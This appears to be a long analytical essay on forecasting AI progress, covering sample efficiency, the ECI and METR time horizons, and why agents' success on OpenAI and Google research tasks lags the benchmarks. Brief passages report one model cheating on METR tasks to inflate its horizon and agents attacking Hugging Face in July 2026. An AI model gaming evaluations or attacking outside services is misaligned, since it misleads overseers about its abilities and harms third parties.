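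The trends also cannot continue for long. If the trend for one simulated walking task continued, a robot would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which Dorner considered almost certainly impossible. All the tasks were simulated, and the existing benchmarks for real robots had too few results to measure a trend. The doubling times are therefore a useful record of researchers' progress on popular simulated tasks over a few years, but weak evidence about physical robots or language models today.

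### Patel's argument about language models

AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the amount of data models need has barely fallen in recent years. In his view, models have improved mainly because developers gave them more, better and more varied data, and used compute to produce it.

Patel includes reinforcement learning in this, because it uses compute to create new training data from the model's own successful attempts. The model has to succeed sometimes for this to work, so developers pay experts to write example solutions and marking guides for each skill, including narrow ones such as turning old documents into polished Word files. He says that each skill takes hundreds of experts, and that a model may attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would practise it once or twice.

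Patel also points to how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch AI had reported that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. He thinks the gap is small because competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but cannot see its training methods. This argument is weaker, since methods also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, his later experiment with J. Han, allows a rough check. When developers divide compute efficiently between model size and training text, the text needed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so the 3.7x compute saving from better recipes between 2019 and 2025 would have reduced it by only about 1.9x. At that rate, sample efficiency doubles about every six and a half years. Better datasets saved more, but they improved the material rather than the model's ability to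 learn from it. The recipe developers were not trying to save text, but the result still supports Patel's description of ordinary training.

### Whether larger models would need less text

Larger models learn more from each token, so developers might need less text if they make models bigger. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel estimates that leading models have around 5 trillion parameters. If a connection is comparable to a parameter, models could grow by a factor of 20 before they matched the brain's size.

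Patel replies that size can save only so much. The loss formula from the previous section, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, has separate penalties for limited size (N) and limited text (D). When a developer divides compute optimally, the size penalty is β/α times the text penalty. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so the text penalty can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss is back where it started. The amount of text can therefore shrink by a factor of

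(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The original Chinchilla estimates were 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which gives about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10.

The Chinchilla formula may be wrong for this purpose, because researchers fitted it to models that read each text once. It implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, repeating the text as many times as helped. Larger models benefited more from extra text. The paper proposed a formula in which the effects of model size and amount of text depend on each other. Its error in predicting results for the largest amount of text was about a fifth of the Chinchilla formula's.

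The factor of 8.5 is therefore unreliable when text is scarce. But the new formula also levels off as models grow, so it is not evidence that size alone could make up for a shortage of several orders of magnitude.

### Training with little text and plenty of compute

Language-model developers long had little reason to train on less text, but that is changing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that each year web text grows about 3% while pre-training compute grows fourfold. They asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute.

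The standard approach is to enlarge the model and train it repeatedly on the same text. In one set of experiments, this helped at first, but then the models overfitted, meaning they memorised the training text and became worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues prevented this with weight decay, an old technique that pulls parameters towards zero, at up to about 30 times the usual strength. Results then kept improving as models got larger. The best single model matched what the standard approach would have achieved with 2.09 times as much text. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further, perhaps because each model learns different patterns. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each matched the standard approach with 3.75 times as much text. The headline figure of 5.17 times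 is an estimate for infinitely many models of infinite size.

NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest that began in 2026, fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and sets no limit on compute. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that a group of models had matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, a tenfold reduction in data achieved within a few weeks.

Xu and colleagues measured a smaller improvement in models that already used strong weight decay. They trained each model on the ordinary text and on copies with random words hidden, to keep it from relying too heavily on memorised details.

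| Method | Distinct text used | Data saved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One larger model with strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200M tokens | 2.09x measured, 2.29x estimated limit | 1.4B parameters, 8 passes |
| Several models averaged (Kim and colleagues) | 200M tokens | 3.75x measured, 5.17x estimated limit | Five models of 1.4B parameters |
| Hiding random words (Xu and colleagues) | 200M–400M tokens | About 1.3x, estimated | A second forward pass at each step |
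| Several models averaged (Q Labs) | 100M tokens | 10x measured | 18B parameters in total |

The savings have different baselines, so multiplying them together would be a mistake. They also depend on how well researchers tuned those baselines. Earlier studies found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, did better than ordinary ones when text was scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced this, but the advantage largely disappeared once they trained both kinds of model with strong weight decay.

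Training Kim and colleagues' five models takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if each makes 16 passes over the text, as their tuning rule suggests. A compute-optimal model for one pass over the same text would have about 10 million parameters and take 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly 11,000 times less, but it would also be much worse. Running the finished system does not have to take much compute. Kim and colleagues trained one small model on the output of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit of using all eight.

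It is unclear whether savings like these would carry over to leading models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predicted that the saving would stay about the same with more text. Leading models train on more than 10 trillion tokens, over 6,000 times as many. Improvements in loss also don't correspond closely to improvements in useful abilities. Xu and colleagues' method raised one model's accuracy on a test of yes-or-no questions, but only from 45%, which is worse than guessing, to 55%.

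Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on an existing model with 3 billion parameters. After further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, a group of eight models scored 40.6% on average, while a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They originally described this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the abstract of the 2026 conference version does not include that claim. Some of the gain came from ordinary tuning. A smaller batch size alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model that used all the data did not get the same tuning.

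These results mean the slow progress Patel describes is at least partly because researchers had other priorities. Once they tried, they found data savings of 4x to 10x fairly quickly, mostly by combining techniques that had existed for years. Retuning Rainbow produced a similar jump on Atari. Such gains are hard to repeat, because researchers can add a missing technique only once.

### Models trained on a childhood's worth of words

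BabyLM gives a more direct comparison with people. Its main tracks limit the training text to 100 million or 10 million words. Since 2025 the rules have also limited the total number of words a model trains on, counting repeats, to ten times the size of the text. The organisers added this limit partly because extra passes over the text had improved scores in 2024, which favoured teams with more compute.

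Year-to-year progress has been slow. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' baselines on overall score. Those baselines included the previous year's winning design. Some entries in the 10-million-word track did beat the baselines. More compute did not clearly lead to better scores in either track.

The models learned some abilities much better than others. On a grammar test, some of the 2025 models came close to Llama 70B, a far larger model trained on far more text. On a broader set of language tasks, they scored well below both Llama and people. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) concluded from the first BabyLM competition that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet the way people do.

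The 2026 results for 10 million words are similar. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their own system was leading in early September with 42.25 points, against 41.80 for the best rival. The differences between the top entries are small compared with what all of them still cannot do. Their scores on a test of everyday physical knowledge ranged from 36 to 41, while guessing would give 37.5. On a test that asks where an object is after someone has moved it, they scored between 17 and 29.

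### How long the gap would take to close

*BabyBabelLM* (2025) puts an English speaker's exposure from infancy to maturity at under 100 million words and the training data of current language models at over 10 trillion words, which implies a ratio of at least 100,000. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives 100 million words for a 13-year-old and 15 trillion tokens for the language model Llama 3, a ratio of about 150,000. Both papers take the human figure from the same 2017 study, so their estimates are not independent. Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, and puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. His figures imply a ratio between 50,000 and a few million.

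Suppose models need 10⁵ times more text than people to reach the same ability. The number of doublings in sample efficiency needed to close the gap is

ln(100,000) / ln(2) = 16.6

Doubling every 6 months, this takes 8.3 years, and doubling every 12 months, it takes 16.6 years.

| Gap between model and person | Doublings | Years if doubling takes 6 months | Years if doubling takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
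| 10⁴ | 13.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 10⁵ | 16.6 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| 10⁶ | 19.9 | 10.0 | 19.9 |

The doubling times in the table are assumptions. They fall within Dorner's range for games and simulated robots, but nobody has shown that language models have improved this quickly. At the rate implied by the public training recipes, 16.6 doublings would take more than a century. A single technique that cut leading models' data needs tenfold would remove 3.3 doublings, shortening the estimate by 1.7 years at the table's faster rate and 3.3 years at its slower one. The estimate depends much more on the doubling time than on the exact size of the gap.

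The size of the gap between people and models is uncertain, mainly because they don't end up with the same abilities. A leading model covers law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, and no person learns all of that from 100 million words. The ratio compares how much text people and models have used, not how much they would need to reach the same level. The BabyLM results suggest that the gap may already be small for English grammar, but it could be very large for learning an unfamiliar job.

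Developers also use more text than they need to. Patel and Han say that leading models are trained on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text for their size. The extra text lets developers use a smaller model, which is cheaper to run. Some of the gap therefore comes from a business decision, and developers could reduce it by training larger models on less text.

Patel estimates that counting sight, sound and other sensory information would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap considerably. But he notes that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* recalled, without checking, that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. If so, people born blind learn normally from a small fraction of the usual input,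 and the volume of sensory data cannot explain much of the human advantage.

Another objection is that evolution had already done much of the learning before a child's first word. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, most of which does not code for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have passed on an already trained brain. It could have passed on a very good learning method, including what the brain tries to predict and how strongly it responds to errors. That would explain why people learn efficiently, but it doesn't mean AI systems can do the same without someone discovering a similarly good method.

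A reader in the online discussion *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) objected that the fair comparison is with in-context learning, since a trained model can pick up a new programming language from a few examples in its prompt. This is a reasonable comparison with adult learning, which also relies on prior knowledge. But prompts are limited in length, and the same reader accepted that models become less reliable as prompts get longer. A model may also succeed because its training data included something similar, so the number of examples in the prompt is a poor measure of how well it would learn something unfamiliar.

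### Which milestones better sample efficiency would bring forward

Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe used a simple model in 2020 to study the effects of better data efficiency. If performance depends on the amount of data and how efficiently a system uses it, better efficiency can let developers with little data reach a level that previously required a lot, and let those who already have a lot reach a higher level. The gain for data-rich developers affects when a milestone is first reached, while the gain for everyone else affects how widely the ability spreads.

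To turn this into a date, let R be the amount of data a milestone would need with today's methods, s the amount that developers can collect each year, and e the gain in sample efficiency. Starting with no data, collecting enough takes

years = R / (s × e)

If a robot skill needs 10 million hours of demonstrations and 1 million hours become available each year, getting enough data would take 10 years. If the system could learn the skill from a tenth as much data, it would take one year. The skill also requires enough compute, so it arrives only when both the data and the compute are available. These figures and those in the table are invented for illustration.

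| Wait for data and for compute | Date with today's methods | Date if the tenfold gain costs nothing | Date if the gain needs 100x more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years for data, 4 for compute | 10 years | 4 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 years for data, 6 for compute | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

The last column assumes that compute grows fivefold a year, so a 100-fold increase takes 2.9 years. A method that saves data but uses a lot of compute can still be worth using when a lack of data causes the delay, but developers would keep the old method if the delay came from a lack of compute, because saving data wouldn't help. Better sample efficiency also can't bring forward a milestone when the delay comes from customers who haven't bought a product or regulators who haven't approved it.

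Robotics has the most to gain from better sample efficiency. Dorner reports that Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe identified it as an area where data is the bottleneck and where better efficiency would probably make new uses possible for many developers. Real robots are slow and expensive, and they break. Patel observes that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to train robots for complex, open-ended work. Better simulators could have a similar effect to better sample efficiency, because they let a robot practise cheaply before it handles real objects.

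AI developers can sometimes make progress without matching human sample efficiency, as they have in driving. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager has seen, even counting 16 years of everyday experience. They could still build driving systems because they could afford to collect that much data. Poor sample efficiency delays a milestone longer when the data is harder to get, but prevents it only if nobody can collect enough.

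More data is less likely to make up for inefficient learning when a model has to learn on the job. A new employee learns one company's customers, software and unwritten rules from a few months of experience, and there may be no larger dataset to buy. If a model needed 1,000 times as much experience, it would take 250 years to learn what the employee learns in three months. Many copies of the model could share what they learn, but only if the company has enough similar work for them. In-context learning may be good enough for some jobs, in which case AI would reach the milestones for those jobs sooner, without any improvement in training.

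Long projects also provide feedback slowly. Suppose a system learns to run year-long projects from their final results and needs 1,000 results. A company that runs 10 such projects at a time would wait 100 years. If the system needed only 20 results, the wait would be two years. More chips don't shorten the projects, but a good simulation or useful feedback along the way could reduce the number of complete projects needed.

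Common office tasks have less to gain from AI that learns from less data because, as Patel points out, developers can train a model on a frequent task once, at great expense, and then use it billions of times. AI companies' fast-growing revenue suggests that this works well for many valuable tasks. But Patel thinks many jobs regularly involve problems that no one could have included in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

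Training on programming and mathematics problems with automatic checks also depends less on human data, because models can produce their own practice attempts, though they still need suitable problems. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) described a shortage of useful practice environments as a type of data constraint that was limiting reinforcement learning at the time. It predicted that companies would fairly soon build enough environments to use the compute they had.

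Automating AI research falls in between. Many experiments give a clear result within hours, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Patel says AI companies plan to automate this research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. He leaves open whether they could do so while learning so much less efficiently than people. If they can, better sample efficiency would have little effect on when AI research becomes automated, but it could bring forward later milestones in robotics and learning on the job.

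## Whether the measured curves track the milestones

A trend in test scores can predict when a milestone will arrive only if the scores and the milestone move together. Forecasters often extrapolate two measures of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both have risen quickly since 2023, the ECI in a nearly straight line and the time horizon exponentially. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how their own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) perform on everyday research work. The tasks those agents complete reliably are far shorter than one would expect from the benchmarks.

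### How the ECI works

The ECI combines 37 benchmarks in the version that Todd describes. The Rosetta Stone method behind it gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score with

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI looks for the values that best match all the known scores at once, so it can compare two models that took different tests, provided other models link those tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch fixed it partly by setting the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130.

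In this formula, a model's odds of success (its success rate divided by its failure rate) are e^(a(C − D)), so each extra point of capability multiplies the odds by the same factor. Suppose capability rises steadily, by enough to multiply the odds on one benchmark by ten each year. Scores that start at 1% will reach about 9% after one year, 50% after two, 91% after three and 99% after four. Over those four years, the same models' capability grows linearly, their odds grow exponentially, and their scores follow an S-curve.

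METR's formula for the time horizon has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. Linear growth in capability therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

### The same models in points and in hours

The table combines ECI scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* with METR's time horizons. The horizon for o1 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

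| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours 34 minutes |

The step from o1 to GPT-5 was smaller than the step from GPT-4 to o1 when measured by the ECI, but larger when measured by the horizon. The ECI rose by 16.5 points from GPT-4 to o1 and by 7.7 points from o1 to GPT-5. The horizon rose by about 36 minutes in the first step and by almost three hours, nearly five times as much, in the second.

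People who argue about AI timelines often overlook that the same progress can be linear in one unit and exponential in another. Hanania, a commentator who considers AI a normal technology, quotes a critic who says that METR's horizon, the ECI and RE-Bench (a set of research-engineering tasks) all "show rapid, exponential growth in recent years". That description fits the horizon when it is measured in hours. But the ECI has gained roughly the same number of points each year since 2024, so its growth is exponential only when converted into another unit.

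ECI points are usually converted to time horizons with a rule of thumb of five points per doubling, which Naam gives for the 80% horizon in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Under this rule, a straight line in points and an exponential in hours lead to the same date. Naam reads METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as about 4 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 5.4 doublings, or 27 points, which is 23 months at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. A doubling time of 4.3 months also gives 23 months.

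Two forecasters who disagree about whether progress is linear or exponential may therefore expect the milestone in the same year. The real disagreement is about whether the conversion between their units will keep working and whether either unit measures what the milestone requires.

### How well the conversion holds

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. If five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, the horizon would have doubled every seven and a half months before April 2024 and every four months since. These figures are close to METR's published doubling times for the longer and shorter periods, respectively.

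The two breaks differ in size, though. Epoch AI estimates that the growth of METR's horizon accelerated by only 40%, starting in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months rather than four. If five points always equalled one doubling, both measures would have sped up by the same percentage, so either the difference is noise or the conversion rate has changed. The three models in the table gained about four points for each doubling of the 50% horizon, so five is a rough average at best.

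Before METR published a result for Claude Mythos, Todd used Anthropic's version of the index (AECI) to predict an 80% horizon of about 6 hours. METR measured about 4 hours, a difference equivalent to roughly three index points. The prediction was fairly good for a rule of thumb, but three points is more than two months of progress at the current rate.

The ECI is uncertain by more than that. Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which spans about half a year's progress. When the scores are converted into task lengths, the top of that interval is 2.6 times the bottom. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

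Which model leads also depends on the choice of benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. When Epoch uses only mathematics benchmarks, Astra scores 170. When it uses only software engineering benchmarks, Astra scores 164 and falls behind Fable 5.1, at 167. Someone forecasting when AI will automate programming might reasonably prefer the software score and conclude that Anthropic is ahead.

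Todd found a similar problem with Claude Mythos. On Anthropic's index, it appeared to make six months of progress in two months, but outsiders estimated that it was about on trend on Epoch's index. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks. He also noted that Anthropic had set a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, which made all of Anthropic's numbers too high. A commenter replied that the outside estimate was a conversion of Anthropic's own figures, so the two results were not independent. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic also uses Anthropic's index. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI after allowing for growth in research compute.

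OpenAI's version of the ECI shows a smaller difference. It has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), while Epoch measures a rise of 14 points a year from late 2024.

All these indexes consist mostly of tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Much of researchers' work consists of such tasks.

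### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave the first detailed figures on how often agents succeed at the tasks that an AI company's researchers give them. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

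In a second report under the same title, published in November, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam's 16-minute estimate of the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks already includes an upward adjustment, because some failures may come from researchers' ambiguous or impossible instructions or from errors in the agents' tools. Google published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, from which Naam estimates a horizon of 9 minutes. Extrapolating METR's benchmark with the ECI gives a horizon of just under 9 hours in OpenAI's case, 33 times Naam's estimate, and a little over 6 hours in Google's, 41 times Naam's estimate.

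A rough calculation reproduces the benchmark figure for OpenAI. If Mythos has an ECI of about 161 and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, then GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 166, is one doubling ahead and should have a horizon of about 8 hours. Nobody had measured Astra's horizon directly, so part of the 33-fold gap between the benchmark horizon and the horizon at work could be an error in the conversion. Even if Astra's benchmark horizon were only 4 hours, it would still be 15 times as long as the horizon at work.

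Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which fits Naam's conclusion. It adds that people remain involved even where AI is automating parts of the work. Anthropic has not released comparable data on task lengths, so these results cover two of the three companies with leading models.

### How much of the gap is real

Some of the gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR times skilled professionals who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers mostly work on code and experiments they know well. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long those researchers would need, rather than how long an outsider would need, the same work counts as a much shorter task at OpenAI than at METR. Dividing the gaps by ten would leave about 3.3-fold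 for OpenAI and 4.1-fold for Google, or about two doublings. But ten is the top of the range, and OpenAI's September report does not specify whose working time the classifier estimates.

Another part may come from the instructions, since a researcher may ask for something vague and change the goal halfway through. Naam treats this messiness as a normal part of work, and for a forecast of automated research he is right to count most of it, because an AI that needs perfectly specified tasks still depends on people to specify them. But failing at a request that no engineer could fulfil is not evidence about AI, and it is unknown how many of the requests are like this.

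Drawing a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two October success rates, each placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives a rough estimate of the effect. With no adjustment for impossible tasks, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, the horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes. If a fifth were impossible, it would be about 44 minutes, and the gap with the benchmark would still be twelvefold. This supports Naam's claim that such adjustments do not change his overall conclusion.

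Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and evaluate models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. No single horizon describes all of these categories, and the weakest ones will delay full automation the longest.

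Agents can be useful despite low reliability. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports an OpenAI survey in which 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents that finish barely a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone can meet that definition, because it allows human direction and sets no success rate. A forecaster using the 80% horizon would have predicted this milestone years later than OpenAI says it reached it.

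### Whether performance at work is catching up

A constant gap would only delay a milestone, but Naam argues that the gap is widening. He bases this on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario would imply. If he is right, the benchmark's growth rate is the wrong one to extrapolate.

OpenAI's success rates allow a check over a slightly longer period. The table uses the same kind of curve as before, with one drawn through the two March figures and another through the two October figures.

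| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

Performance on OpenAI's own work has grown almost as fast as on the benchmark when measured at 50% success, but has hardly grown at 80%, which agrees with Naam. The growth rates differ because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, so their success rate now falls more gently as tasks get longer. METR found similar growth at 50% and 80% on its benchmark, but this doesn't seem to hold for OpenAI's work.

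The 50% row is more reliable. By October, agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at a given low success rate had more than doubled in seven months. The 80% figures come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 36% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 13 minutes, showing no growth. Naam also had success rates for shorter tasks, so his estimate avoids this weakness, but failures unrelated to length would still lower it. An agent that misunderstands one request in ten will do so even on five-minute tasks, however much it improves at long projects.

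Changes in what researchers delegate could distort the trend in either direction. OpenAI says its researchers now give agents longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks within each length range have also become harder, the success rates understate the improvement. But OpenAI warned in November that changes in delegation might explain part of the gain, and its September report gives some evidence for this. Use of agents had grown especially fast for monitoring runs and technical help, which are among the tasks they do best. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 40% of all others, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 30% of tasks would raise the overall success rate from 44% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

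OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so joining the September and November series would be misleading. The months Naam chose were also unusual. On 20 July, after agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with many more restrictions. In August it moved GPT-6 Astra into more secure research environments. These measures could have delayed better models or made it harder for agents to finish routine work, though OpenAI does not report how they affected success rates. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a lasting growth rate, and Google's single chart cannot show growth.

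### Measuring the longest tasks

The benchmark measurements are also becoming less certain. METR can estimate a model's horizon accurately only if its tasks include some that the model usually fails. METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones a month later. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. That range extends from slightly below GPT-5.2's central estimate, the previous high, to about 11 times that estimate. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

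At four months per doubling, going from 5 hours to 66 takes 15 months. The uncertainty grows with each better model, because the longest task in the set would take a person about 30 hours. Todd's estimate of a 40-hour horizon for Mythos at 50% success was longer than any task METR could have used to test it.

Cheating has become an even larger source of uncertainty. One model tested in 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 11 hours when METR counted its cheating runs as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. This 24-fold difference is nearly as large as Naam's gap for OpenAI. The lower figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, but the higher one gives credit for work the model did not do. For a milestone such as automated research, the lower figure is probably the better guide, since a company gains nothing from an agent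 that tricks a scoring program.

Measuring performance on longer tasks will not settle what the horizon means for real jobs. One of Todd's readers once expected that an AI able to finish projects of several weeks would soon manage projects of several months, because both need planning and error correction, but he changed his mind after considering human engineers. A junior developer may deliver a major feature in a few weeks with little supervision and still be unable to lead development of a million-line program. Larger projects require different skills as well as more hours, so measuring tasks by human working time may overstate how close a model is to running such projects.

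OpenAI's researchers say that agents lack "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. This fits the weakness in judgement that Kinniment and colleagues found. OpenAI's data on delegation also fit the claim, since high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what agents wrote.

### How long a 33-fold gap would take to close

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings (2⁵ = 32). If performance at work doubles every four months, as it has on the benchmark, agents will reach today's benchmark horizon in real work 20 months from now, and every later milestone measured in task length will also arrive 20 months after the benchmark trend implies. That delay is smaller than many forecasters' stated uncertainty.

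The delay is much longer if performance at work grows more slowly. The milestone in the table is a horizon of one working month (167 hours) at 80% success. If a model's benchmark horizon starts at just under 9 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach the milestone in 1.4 years. Agents at work start from a horizon of 16 minutes and need 9.3 doublings.

| Doubling time at work | Years to a one-month horizon at work | Years later than on the benchmark |
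|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 7 months | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| 19 months | 14.7 | 13.3 |

The gap would also grow from 33-fold to about 80-fold within a year if performance at work doubled every seven months, so a widening gap is compatible with fast progress. The expert-time correction matters less here than the growth rate. If agents at work were ten times closer to the benchmark, they would need 6.0 doublings instead of 9.3, and would reach the milestone in 3.5 years at seven months per doubling or 9.4 years at 19 months.

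The forecast also depends on whether a milestone needs 80% reliability. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents start from a horizon of about 2.2 hours that doubles about every five months, and they would reach a one-month horizon in 2.6 years. At 80% success, the same data give 14.7 years. A 50% success rate may be acceptable when a researcher can run several agents at once and quickly tell which result is good, but it is much less acceptable when checking a month-long project takes weeks.

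## How well trend forecasts have done

Forecasts of a one-month horizon can't be checked yet, but many AI forecasts from past decades can, because the dates they gave have passed.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores. At the time, the best model scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best score was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, where they predicted 57% and the best model reached 67.5%. However, they overestimated how quickly image classifiers would get better at resisting deliberately misleading pictures.

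In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. The median expert thought an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster thought 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the superforecasters' good records on other subjects evidently didn't help them much with this question.

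In one robotics test, AI also improved more than any curve fitted to its first result would have predicted. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes the test, in which Anthropic had AI try to get a four-legged robot to carry out a set of tasks. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks at all, and people working with AI took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7, working alone, did all but one of them in under ten minutes.

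Forecasts of more distant milestones can't be scored yet, but forecasters have been revising them. AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in a later survey. Forecasters who use all the evidence should not be able to predict which way they will next revise their forecast, so repeated moves towards earlier dates suggest that respondents had been too slow to take in new results, though two revisions are weak evidence.

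According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), members of FRI's current panel surveyed in April and May also expected AI to have more impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. FRI defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That looks easier than AI Impacts' milestone, which includes physical work, yet the panel's dates are later, which suggests that forecasts depend heavily on who is asked.

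These revisions do not show that the people with the earliest dates were right, because forecasters can move towards a date that turns out to be wrong. According to a two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", expert medians moved 27 years earlier over six years, from about 2060 to about 2033. But 2033 matches the median on the public forecasting site Metaculus, so the comparison is partly between different groups of people.

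### A year of forecasts, scored

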